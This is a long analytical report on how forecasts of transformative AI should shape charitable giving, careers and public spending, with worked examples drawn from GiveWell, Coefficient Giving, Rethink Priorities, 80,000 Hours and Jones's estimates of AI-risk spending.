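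A single project can have both kinds of benefit. Children who avoid malaria may earn more as adults, and GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* puts such long-term income effects at 20–30% of the benefits of its top charities. If a quarter of a malaria net's benefits are income effects that keep only 60% of their value, while the rest keep 92.5%, the net keeps about 84% of its value overall.

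Charity evaluators often use a yearly discount rate instead. In 2022 GiveWell's rate was 4%, of which 1.4 percentage points covered the chance that some upheaval would prevent the expected benefits. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that 1.4 points was too low, because a 50% chance of transformative AI within 18 years is equivalent to 3.8% a year, before counting wars or any other upheaval. Raising the overall rate to 7% would cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of treating children for intestinal worms by about 45%, because the main benefit is higher earnings in adulthood. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* tentatively recommended keeping the 1.4 points because it was roughly in line with other estimates.

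Forecasts from 2026 support a higher figure. The expert panel gave a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, or about 3% a year. But a reader of the 2022 article noted that AI could transform rich countries years before it affects the poorest, which would justify a smaller discount. The reader also suggested that saving a life might become more valuable if AI lets the people saved live longer or better. A funder should therefore not apply a discount meant for future earnings to deaths prevented now.

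It is easy to overstate how much all this favours quick results. Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, separates "fast" projects, such as pain relief, from "slow" ones, such as education or animal welfare laws. In one of Cook's examples, the best fast project does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much over the long run. Suppose the slow project produces one unit of benefit a year for 20 years and the fast one produces five units at once. If AI has a 3% chance of ending the slow benefits each year, the slow project still produces about 15 units in expectation, three times as many as the fast one. The two would be equal if the yearly chance were about 20%.

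### Malaria

Nets lose little value under this procedure because they work soon after families hang them up. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history* describes a grant for 92 million nets, half of which GiveWell believed nobody else would have funded. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, an employee of the Against Malaria Foundation, speaking personally, said AI timelines make no difference to the daily work of distributing nets. The employee was watching vaccines, new insecticides and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through wild mosquitoes.

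AI affects the case for funding drug research more than the case for buying malaria nets, because it can take over part of the search for compounds. That makes trial sites and drug regulators in African countries more valuable, since they would have more good candidates to test. A malaria funder who takes AI seriously might therefore keep buying nets and move some research money from discovery to testing.

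### Biosecurity

AI raises the value of existing work most clearly in biosecurity, because if it gives attackers the knowledge they lack, their main remaining obstacle will be getting the ingredients for a weapon.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* can be used to estimate the increase. The median expert put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The second figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against misuse and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures remove 0.85 percentage points of risk. Without the AI capability they could remove at most the original 0.3 points, so on these figures AI makes them at least 2.8 times as valuable.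 A biosecurity funder can't claim all of this increase, because guarding the models counts as AI safety effort.

It is unclear how far AI has removed the knowledge barrier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on the question. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. The two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that the models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Bad advice therefore held the novices back, not just a lack of practical skill. Newer models might help them more, but only another trial could show this.

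A funder of DNA screening can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI makes screening three times as valuable, a 60% chance that it changes nothing, and a 10% chance that attackers learn to evade screening and halve its value. The adjusted value is 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.55 times the original.

The work has also become easier to advance and less neglected. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces how screening in the United States went from a voluntary industry practice to a subject of executive and legislative action. Both parties and industry support such action, but a deadlocked Congress could still delay it. A donor should ask which parts of the work would go ahead without their help. AI can also help defend against biological threats, and *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology,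 2026) calls for giving this at least as much attention as the threat. AI may make slow, manual methods of detecting outbreaks less worth funding.

### Nuclear risk

Work that lowers the risk of nuclear war does good in each year that the risk is lower, so part of its benefit comes before AI can change much. After that, the work could become more valuable if rivalry over AI makes crises more frequent and leaves leaders less time to decide. It could also become pointless if AI causes a catastrophe or the rival powers reach a lasting settlement.

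Suppose a project improves emergency communication between two nuclear powers for 15 years and would be equally beneficial each year if AI changed nothing. The probabilities here are invented.

| What happens after year 5 | Chance | Share of the original benefit |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes little | 60% | 100% |
| Rivalry over AI doubles the yearly benefit | 25% | 167% |
| The project no longer matters | 15% | 33% |

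The project is worth about 107% of its original value. A funder could therefore expect radical change and still leave the nuclear budget almost as it was. But the result is sensitive to the second row. If rivalry did not affect the project's value, the figure would be only 90%.

### Climate change

Most of the benefit of cutting emissions arrives over many decades, which gives AI more time to reduce that benefit. AI might produce cheaper batteries or better ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air, but people would still have to get permission for power lines and build them. The 2022 tournament's forecasters were too cautious about AI but too hopeful about clean hydrogen, which suggests that rapid progress in software does not quickly lower the cost of physical equipment. Rethink Priorities warns that AI's own demand for energy may speed up climate change unless the energy comes from cleaner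 sources, and that greater efficiency could increase total energy use.

A column in the Taipei Times (2024) proposes giving lower priority to reversible problems if AI will make them cheaper to fix. In its example, a repair that costs $10 billion today will cost $5 billion in ten years. Waiting makes sense if the problem does less than $5 billion of damage over those ten years, or $500 million a year. If there is a 50% chance that the price falls, the expected saving is $2.5 billion, and waiting makes sense only if the damage is below $250 million a year.

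The rule cannot justify delay when the damage would be permanent. AI may one day remove carbon dioxide cheaply, but it probably won't restore a melted ice sheet or every lost species. A climate funder who expects rapid AI progress should therefore move money towards preventing permanent losses and towards the laws and power grids that new technology will need.

### Farmed animals

AI could end factory farming by making meat from cultured cells much cheaper than meat from animals. The Rethink Priorities team at first argued that building the factories to produce cultured meat would take years. A reader replied that investors could build many at once, perhaps within a couple of years of AI designing an efficient process. Clatterbuck agreed that this part of the argument was weak and said the main obstacles were social and legal. Some people may refuse cultured meat even when it is cheap, and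 farmers may persuade governments to restrict it.

Advocacy to keep cultured meat legal becomes more valuable if AI makes cultured meat good. Work against new methods that would let farms use AI to confine more animals at lower cost also becomes more valuable, because laws against those methods will be harder to pass once companies have invested in them. AI has less effect on the value of campaigns to free hens from cages, because they relieve suffering within a few years. These campaigns will remain useful for longer if people are slow to change what they eat.

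AI wealth is also making farmed animal welfare less neglected. In *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million*, Fore (2026) reports a Coefficient Giving grantmaker's estimate that donors tied to the AI industry gave about $40 million to help farmed animals in the first seven months of 2026. A fundraiser told Fore that the whole movement had historically spent less in a year than McDonald's earns in two weeks. Because the field is so small, new donations could lower the value of the next dollar more than any technology does.

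### Economic development

AI most weakens the case for programmes that raise incomes slowly. *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people* suggests that anyone who expects AI to go well should expect very rapid growth, and so should be less excited about deworming. Extra earnings in 2045 matter less to people who are already much richer. In the pessimistic scenario, AI takes the jobs that treated children would have done, and the higher earnings may never come. Cash given to a poor family this year avoids both problems.

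Rapid growth might also bypass poor countries. The most reliable way for a country to catch up has been to move workers from farms into factories that export cheap goods. Rethink Priorities fears that automation will remove the advantage of low wages, and that AI will take over call centres, data entry and basic programming, which some economists had hoped would replace factory work. It also expects AI to help authoritarian governments watch their citizens, and to send money from minerals such as cobalt to rulers who already govern badly. It sees the clearest gains in health and farming, but doubts that problems in these areas are what hold most poor countries back. The analysis leaves superintelligence aside, so it is a better guide to the next decade than to the most extreme forecasts.

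These dangers make some development work more valuable, including advice on trade, taxes and regulating foreign AI companies. The success of this work depends on governments wanting to use it. Rethink Priorities recommends investing in AI tools for government only after seeing evidence of political will, since tax-collection software achieves little if officials won't collect taxes from the powerful.

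### Work between the categories

Some of this work fits neither a traditional health budget nor an AI safety budget. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* invited proposals for it, with a budget of $10–30 million. The funder wanted projects that prepare for AI's effects on health and prosperity, particularly among the global poor. It excluded catastrophic risks, which it left to its separate AI fund, and "AI for good" projects that merely use AI as a tool. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) stressed the latter distinction to academics there who were considering applying.

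Coefficient Giving described several possible futures. AI might compress decades of medical progress into a few years, leaving trials, approval and distribution as the main obstacles. It might produce enough growth to end poverty without ensuring that the poor received any of it. It might also remove the factory and service jobs through which poor countries have developed. The examples of fundable work range from a report costing under $100,000 on which stages of drug development AI will speed up, to a team costing over $1 million that would help a government redesign its welfare payments. Coefficient Giving also suggested research on how charity evaluators should change their calculations, which would give the adjustment procedure a sounder basis.

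Coefficient Giving says the vast majority of its work on health and growth does not focus on transformative AI. The new money equals only 1–3% of the $1 billion it has allocated to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. A small sum is reasonable for a field with few organisations and no record of results, and the funder says it does not know which future to expect. Some projects depend more than others on how AI develops. Better trial sites in poor countries would help test ordinary medicines even if AI led to no discoveries, while a plan for sharing the gains from explosive growth is useful only if that growth happens.

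## Dividing a donor's budget or a career between problems

After adjusting each project for AI, a donor has estimates that rest on different facts and moral assumptions. The donor then needs a rule for turning these estimates into a budget, and reasonable rules can give opposite answers from the same estimates.

### The same scores under different rules

Suppose a donor with $100 million takes two outlooks seriously, and has 40% credence in outlook A and 60% in outlook B. Credence is the probability the donor gives to an outlook's being right. On outlook A, a dollar of AI safety work scores 10 and a dollar of health work scores 1. On outlook B, AI safety work scores 0.5 and health work scores 2. A donor who maximises expected value multiplies each score by the credence and adds the results:

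> AI safety: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 4.3
>
> health: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6

If these scores stayed the same however much the donor gave, the donor should give all $100 million to AI safety. In practice, a problem's score falls as its best projects become fully funded. Suppose the AI score falls by 0.05 with each million dollars, while the health score stays at 1.6. The donor should then fund AI safety until its score reaches 1.6, which takes $54 million, and give the other $46 million to health. At that point, moving a dollar from one to the other gains nothing. Economists call this equalising marginal returns. Someone with $10,000 barely changes either score, so by the same rule they should give everything to AI safety.

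All this assumes that a 10 on outlook A means five times as much as a 2 on outlook B. A donor who doubts it can first divide each outlook's scores by that outlook's maximum, so that the best option on either outlook scores 1:

> AI safety: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55
>
> health: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.64

Health now ranks first. With the original scores, AI safety ranks first whenever the donor's credence in outlook A is above about 14%. After rescaling, that credence has to be above about 45%. Dividing by the maximum is only one way to rescale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord studied statistical methods of rescaling, and their work became the basis of a chapter in *Moral Uncertainty*.

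Some donors avoid comparing the scores. They can divide the money by credence, giving $40 million to the best cause under outlook A and $60 million to the best cause under outlook B. Or they can imagine a delegate for each outlook and ask what split the two would agree to. In Nash bargaining, the delegates choose the split that maximises the product of their gains, with each gain raised to the power of the credence in that delegate's outlook. If no money is spent unless they agree, they put about 47% of it into AI safety.

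| Rule | AI safety | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, constant returns | 100% | 0% |
| Expected value, falling returns to AI safety | 54% | 46% |
| Expected value after dividing by each maximum | 0% | 100% |
| Follow the likelier outlook | 0% | 100% |
| Divide by credence | 40% | 60% |
| Nash bargaining | 47% | 53% |

Bargaining is more useful when there are more than two options. Suppose a biosecurity project scores 7 on outlook A and 1.6 on outlook B. The 40–60 split averages 4.6 per dollar on outlook A and 1.4 on outlook B, so both delegates would rather put all the money into biosecurity, even though neither ranks it first. Dividing the budget by credence would give biosecurity nothing, because that method funds only each outlook's first choice.

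The right rule depends on why the outlooks disagree. If they disagree about a fact, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe, both can be scored in lives saved, and rescaling the scores loses information about how much is at stake. If they disagree about whether unborn people matter, their scores may have no common unit, and without rescaling, one outlook could determine the result just because its scores are larger. For example, if AI safety scored 1,000 on outlook A, a credence of 0.15% in A would be enough to give AI safety all the money. A donor can therefore take expected values over the factual questions first, then use rescaling or bargaining for the moral ones.

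### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving divides its money between several plausible outlooks instead of backing only the most likely one, an approach it calls worldview diversification. The usual argument for this starts from diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten outlooks, the best outlook's projects are five times as good as the others', and ten times as much money achieves only twice as much in any one field. Putting everything into the best outlook's projects produces 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while dividing the money equally produces 5 + 9 = 14. But if the best outlook's projects were 20 times as good, concentrating the money would produce 40 units and dividing it would produce 29.

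Another argument for dividing a budget is that people with different values might agree to it before they knew which of them would be rich. Each could promise to fund some of the others' best projects. Whoever became rich would give up only the least useful part of a large budget, and everyone else would gain a lot. In practice, a funder with experienced staff in several fields can also change direction quickly if its views change.

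These arguments are strongest for a large funder that considers several outlooks roughly comparable. They give someone donating $1,000 little reason to split it, and they will not persuade a longtermist who thinks AI work is hundreds of times better than anything else. Equal shares also depend on how finely someone divides the outlooks. A donor who splits money equally between health, AI and animals gives health a third, but would give it half if they listed malaria and poverty separately instead of health.

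Coefficient Giving's leaders disagree about how much value diversification adds. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Alexander Berger sees some extra value in well-tested health programmes as a balance to riskier grants. Otis Reid, who leads the health and wellbeing work, thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for that value.

### Rethink Priorities' parliament and cross-cause model

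Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, proposed handling moral uncertainty with an imagined parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. Rethink Priorities has built a tool based on this idea, in which the user chooses the theories, the projects and the rule the delegates use to decide. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* introduces the rules, which include following a favourite theory, voting and several kinds of bargaining.

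Davis (2025), who runs Rethink Priorities, used the tool in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* to test how much the choice of rule matters. Davis changed only the rule and kept the moral theories, credences and facts the same. Depending on the rule, at least 75% of the money could go to any one of global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risks. Adding a tenth project, on the worst methods of pest control, also changed the result substantially under a voting rule that awards points for each project's rank. Davis concludes that nobody should be very confident that one cause is best, and leans towards diversifying. The results show that the rule matters but not that every rule is equally good, so a donor who can defend one of them has less reason to diversify.

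In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that follows a more detailed model. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes how it works:

1. Researchers estimate what each charitable fund achieves per dollar in its own units, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering averted. They produce a range of simulated results for each fund.
2. They define worldviews, which differ in how much each species matters, how to treat risk and how much to count effects in six periods, from the next few years to more than 500 years away. They can also raise or lower a fund's value to allow for transformative AI.
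3. They convert each fund's results into one score per worldview.
4. The model combines the scores by six different methods, which include Nash bargaining. It hands out the money $2 million at a time and lowers a fund's score after each payment. The final split is a weighted average of the six results.

The Cross-Cause Fund pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, lead poisoning, animal welfare, nuclear policy, biosecurity and AI safety. Donors who disagree with the assumptions behind the split can enter their own in a quiz called Donor Compass. Rethink Priorities had a little over $700,000 to give by the fund's first distribution, but the split is based on a budget of $200 million. A lone donor with $700,000 would do better to give it all to the fund with the highest score. Dividing the money more widely makes sense only if much more money follows, or if other donors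 already meet the top funds' needs.

Several of the model's inputs are rough. At launch it cut the value of all work except AI safety by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI would make that work pointless. Rethink Priorities said this figure came from informal conversations and judgement. A reader doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare when AI was advancing so fast. The reply was that a 90% cut would hardly change that share or give much more to AI. The larger cut would lower the total for catastrophic risks, because it also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. Diminishing returns and attitudes to risk also affect the split, so a stronger belief in transformative AI doesn't automatically move money to AI safety.

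Donors need to know what their next dollar would achieve, but for cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* uses two figures for the average number of hens that a charity's past campaigns helped per dollar. It cuts one of them by 70% to estimate the next dollar's effect, and describes the cut as a rough guess. Its model also leaves out most of the ways in which one funder's grants affect another's. The paper expresses the least confidence in how the model divides money among catastrophic risks, which is the part an AI safety donor would most want to rely on.

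The model is therefore better for testing a decision than for making one. A donor can change one assumption, such as the weight given to a chicken's suffering, and see whether the budget split changes by 2 percentage points or by 40.

### 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI

80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to put nearly all its new effort into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 but had continued to advise on many others. The organisation argued that the risk was large and little work was being done on it, that AGI might arrive soon, and that people could influence it most before laws and norms had settled. It also had too few staff to cover AI properly along with everything else.

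It kept its old articles and continued to list jobs in other fields, but became more selective about those jobs. It chooses new topics by asking how much the work would help AI go better, which leaves room for subjects such as engineered pathogens. It accepted that other fields would become more neglected as a result and called the change a bet that might fail.

One reader wanted 80,000 Hours to start a separate AI organisation and keep its old service, even in a smaller form, because new projects could not soon replace thirteen years of refinement and public trust. The reader also argued that if transformative AI is five years away, the world needs people working on nuclear weapons and pandemics now, whatever they think about AI. 80,000 Hours replied that a second website would not settle what to do with its existing staff and audience, and that its old website didn't convey how urgent it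 thought AI was. It agreed that work on pandemics, nuclear weapons and present suffering remained valuable, but thought its own next efforts would do the most good on AI.

This is a reasonable argument for one organisation with scarce staff. It would be much weaker for a whole movement, because if every adviser made the same choice, nobody would help a good nuclear specialist find a job. The forecast behind the decision has also changed. The original announcement referred to AGI by 2030, but the organisation now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and gives neither period more than a 50% chance. That leaves more time for slow projects and long training, though hardly enough to overturn the argument for concentrating.

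### Coefficient Giving funds both AI safety and global health

Coefficient Giving has increased its spending on several causes at once. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its chief executive wrote in a March 2026 letter that better models had made safety experiments more productive, and that money and talent, rather than a lack of promising research ideas, had become the main limits. Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and supports work that seems useful in many possible futures.

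In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. In July it raised the sum to $1 billion as a one-time increase. Coefficient Giving and its main backer, the foundation Good Ventures, expect far more money for global health in the coming years. More donors will mean fewer cheap opportunities, so a dollar should save more lives now than later. Charities also need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use larger gifts.

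A further reason was that, if transformative AI goes safely, the world could become so much richer that it needs less health aid, which favours spending a fixed health budget sooner. GiveWell was also a convenient recipient for a large sum, because its programmes can grow with little extra work by Coefficient's staff and produce results faster than policy or research.

To spend this much, Coefficient lowered its funding bar for health and wellbeing from about 2,000 to about 1,000. A score of 1,000 means that each dollar does as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient then tried to equalise returns between its grants and GiveWell's, so it had to convert between their scoring systems. It calculated that 1,000 on its scale equals about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark of giving cash to very poor people.

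GiveWell's bar is 6 times the benchmark, or about 1,300 on Coefficient's scale, which is about a third higher than Coefficient's own bar. Taken literally, these figures suggest that Coefficient should move still more money to GiveWell. Coefficient says it may do so, or raise its own bar, if GiveWell's does not fall. But the conversion between the two scales is too uncertain for a gap of this size to show that it should.

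80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving both take AI very seriously, so their beliefs about AI explain only part of the contrast between them. A funder with billions of dollars gets less from each extra dollar as it spends more in a field, while a small advisory organisation is limited by how many staff it has. Coefficient compared the returns on the next dollar only within its health and wellbeing work, so the $1 billion for health doesn't show that it thinks health is as good a use of that dollar as AI safety.

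### Spending now or waiting

A donor who invests money for a year will have more to give, but each dollar may buy less, or the opportunity may disappear. Waiting makes sense only if this product is above 1:

> (1 + investment return) × (1 − fall in what a dollar buys) × (1 − chance that the opportunity disappears)

If waiting earns a 20% return, but a dollar then buys 15% less and there is a 5% chance of losing the opportunity, each dollar held back is worth 1.2 × 0.85 × 0.95, or 0.97, times as much as a dollar given now, so the donor should give now. If prices were not rising, the figure would be 1.14, and waiting would be better.

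In global health, the cost of saving a child's life may rise from $5,000 to $15,000 as new donors arrive. If the rise took five years, a donor's investments would have to grow by almost 25% a year to save as many children later. For AI safety, the chance of losing the opportunity matters more, because money can't prevent a catastrophe that has already happened.

AI could also strengthen the case for saving by producing huge investment returns and new ways to do good. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* suggests that donors who are neutral about risk should consider saving a decent share of their money. As a rule of thumb, it recommends giving away at least 2–8% before transformative AI arrives. It advises donors to give more if they worry about AI safety or doubt that transformative AI will come within a decade. Savers also risk market crashes, government seizure of unusual gains,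 and losing their commitment to giving.

How fast a donor should give also depends on how much money a field can use well. If AI safety organisations can use $20 million well this year, an extra $100 million may only raise salaries. A donor can promise the full sum, spend some of it immediately on training and new grantmakers, and release the rest as the organisations hire. Capacity can grow quickly, though. In March 2026 Coefficient warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year because its grantmakers' time was scarce, but that giving is now on course to nearly triple.

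### Money from AI companies

The largest expected gifts come from AI companies and their owners. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), written before Anthropic went public, calculated that the company's pledge of 5% of its shares would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Anthropic also ran a programme that matched early employees' gifts of shares three to one, and says about half its staff take part in donation matching.

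Not all of this money is meant for AI safety. Anthropic says that its safety research will mostly continue inside the company, and that the new fund will allow other kinds of giving, including responses to AI's effects on jobs. A donor who cuts AI safety grants because of Anthropic's pledge may leave work that nobody else funds.

Donors with AI shares also tend to lose money at the same time. Suppose a charity has three donors, each with 80% of their wealth in AI companies. If those shares fall by 60%, each donor loses 48% of their wealth, and the charity could lose nearly half its income despite having three funders. Coefficient warns that its expectations depend on "some extremely volatile assets" and that the future money may never arrive.

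AI shares are likely to be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work is most urgent, so an AI safety donor has some reason to keep them. A malaria donor does not have this reason, because children need nets whether or not the shares have fallen. Either donor can protect charities by selling enough shares to cover each grant when promising it. Otherwise, if the shares fall, a charity that hired staff because of a three-year grant may lose the money in the second year.

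### Choosing a career

Personal fit matters much more when choosing a career than when donating money. 80,000 Hours thinks most of the very best careers now involve AI, but it does not think everyone should work on it. Someone who would be an average AI policy researcher but an outstanding epidemiologist could do more good in epidemiology, even if AI is the more important problem.

Suppose a 35-year-old has a health job that does 2 units of good a year and could do 4 units a year in AI safety, but has only a 30% chance of finding a suitable job there. Staying in health for 30 years produces 60 units. Spending a year trying to switch, and returning to the old job if that fails, produces 29 × (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2), or about 75 units on average. If the old job is no longer available and the next best one does only 1 unit a year, the average falls to about 55, and staying is better. Keeping the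 old job available, through a leave of absence or by trying AI safety part-time, can therefore matter more than a small difference between the problems.

People who can manage a laboratory, negotiate with a ministry or judge grants will find work in biosecurity, health and AI safety. A narrower skill can be worth more while demand lasts, but it is riskier when the field changes. Long training is also risky because its value depends on when AGI arrives. A five-year doctorate that starts in 2027 ends in 2032, and 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in the years around then than before 2030.

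Fit is hard to predict from a CV. In 2015 Coefficient hired Lewis Bollard to lead its farm animal grants and worried publicly that he was only a couple of years out of law school. By its own count, its farm animal work has since improved the lives of more than 3 billion animals. Coefficient picked this example because it turned out well, so it is weak evidence about the average young recruit. A short trial of the work gives both employer and candidate better evidence of fit than a CV does.

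High pay makes the decision harder. According to Coefficient, some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at AI companies and consider those jobs about as useful as grantmaking, which may be true. Anyone comparing the two should first ask which they would choose at equal pay, and then decide openly how much weight to give the difference in pay.

### Conflicts of interest and the critics

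Many of the people who decide how much AI safety deserves have a personal stake in the answer. Employees who hold AI shares may sincerely want safety research and still prefer the kinds that don't slow their company down. These employees are also becoming major donors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving now offers ready-made funds to people who give more than $250,000 a year. An organisation that tests AI companies' models, or campaigns to restrict them, could come to depend on money from those companies' staff.

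Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement has grown too close to AI companies. Jacob Davis (2026) argues in Jacobin, in *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, that the movement promises to help distant strangers but increasingly funds other effective altruists. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) writes in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that the Silicon Valley elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth.

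The charge of self-funding is partly right. Grants for AI safety training and research go largely to people in a small community, and the grantmakers often know them. Coefficient's chief executive, for example, disclosed that his wife had joined MATS, which Coefficient funds. But the charge does not apply to the largest single commitment of 2026, the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations. Most of that money will pay for things like vaccines, bed nets and vitamin A for poor children with no connection to the movement. Funding insiders is also sometimes correct, since few other people can do certain research. To find out when it is, a funder would have to let outsiders judge the same proposals without seeing the applicants' names.

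Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) objects that warnings of extinction make AI insiders' own work seem extremely important and distract from the harm AI is already doing. Companies do gain if investors believe their product is that powerful. But people without AI shares have also estimated the risk. Superforecasters, who were sceptical of the experts' fears, still gave extinction from AI a 0.38% chance by 2100. The companies' financial motive is a reason to discount their own estimates and use the superforecasters' figure instead.

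Smaller biases affect the calculations themselves. Few funders publish evidence of their own bias, but in 2025 Coefficient and GiveWell each scored a sample of the other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient's researchers rated their own organisation's grants about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell's researchers did. Coefficient attributes this partly to GiveWell's greater scepticism about policy and research. It weighted both sides' views equally, and gave GiveWell slightly more than its calculation suggested because it suspected it was mildly biased towards its own work.

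Rethink Priorities has received grants from four of the organisations whose funds it recommends, and one of its staff advises one of those funds. It discloses these links, plays no part in the organisations' grant decisions and bars the adviser from decisions that concern it. A reader also objected that the research team seemed to lean towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk, which matters in a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices. In the discussion under the Rethink Priorities announcement, its chief executive replied that no organisation in the movement is unbiased. He disputed the reader's account of the team and asked critics to point to particular assumptions, all of which are public. Publishing assumptions helps, but readers can't easily see which questions the team didn't consider. A rival model by people with different backgrounds would be a better check.

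Deference makes all these problems harder to see. If a donor follows Coefficient, a student follows 80,000 Hours, and both organisations relied on the same few researchers, their four opinions may amount to one. A donor should ask whether an endorser made its own estimate before counting the endorsement as evidence.

### When to decide again

A plan needs conditions for changing it, and people judge those conditions more honestly if they write them down before relevant news arrives. 80,000 Hours has set itself a fairly high threshold for abandoning its strategy and planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. A high threshold is sensible because charities lose staff and researchers lose years of work when funders keep changing their minds. Donors and jobseekers could adapt the example thresholds below.

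| Sign | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| Good forecasts of transformative AI move by five years | Slow projects, savings and long training |
| Outside reviewers find that safeguards, rather than weak capabilities, keep models safe | The estimated risk from AI |
| A field's funding doubles within a year | The value of the next dollar there |
| GiveWell or Coefficient changes its bar by a third | The split between health and other causes |
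| AI shares lose half their value | The pace of giving and any promises not yet covered by cash |
| A project misses the results its funder predicted in writing | Whether to renew the grant, and how far to trust similar estimates |
| A jobseeker has no suitable offer after a year | Whether to return to the previous field |

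## Setting the share of public money and policy effort

A donor can back whichever cause looks best without anyone else's agreement. A government spends taxpayers' money, answers to citizens who are alive now, and has to keep paying for schools and pensions whatever it decides about AI. Unlike a donor, it can also make rules that companies must obey.

### Costs that developers leave out

The power to make rules matters because a developer bears only part of the harm it risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build AGI, both of which would suffer a loss D in a catastrophe. A careful leader counts its own loss and releases its system only if the prize is larger than:

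> (investment + chance of catastrophe × D) ÷ chance of safe release

Society loses 2D in a catastrophe, because the other developer suffers as well. Suppose the investment is $10 billion, D is $100 billion and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The leader will release the system for any prize above about $22 billion, but society should want a prize of at least $33 billion. If the prize falls between the two figures, a developer that takes its own safety seriously still releases too early. In reality billions of people share the loss, so the gap is far wider.

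*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds a similar gap in investment. Each investor takes the common risk as given, while a planner acting for everyone would count the risk added by each extra unit of AI capacity. The Stanford economist Charles Jones also thinks that laboratories have little reason to slow down alone. He suggests in an interview with Gilson (2026) that a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, could pay for safety research.

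Rules have costs too, though most of them don't appear in a public budget. Suppose a testing law costs £5 million a year to enforce and costs companies and their customers £500 million in compliance and delayed products. A ministry comparing the law with a £100 million research programme should count its cost as £505 million. If the ministry counts only the £5 million, regulation will seem like good value whatever it achieves. The cost of export controls should be counted the same way, since chip makers bear much of it.

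### Jones's estimate

Governments already put a price on safety when they regulate roads and air pollution. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they will spend to prevent one expected death, about $10 million in the United States. Officials infer it from the money people accept for small changes in risk, such as the extra pay for dangerous jobs.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, this is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP. Jones uses a round 5%. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

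That is the value of removing the whole risk, and a budget also depends on how much risk the money removes. In Jones's full model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for a fixed period, at the end of which everyone either dies or survives. The best budget is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half:

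> remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × ½ⁿ, where n is the number of years' worth of GDP spent

Spending one year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If the danger is ten years away, the model's best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly budget, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
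| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

A very effective programme gets a smaller budget than the baseline one, because it finishes most of the job sooner.

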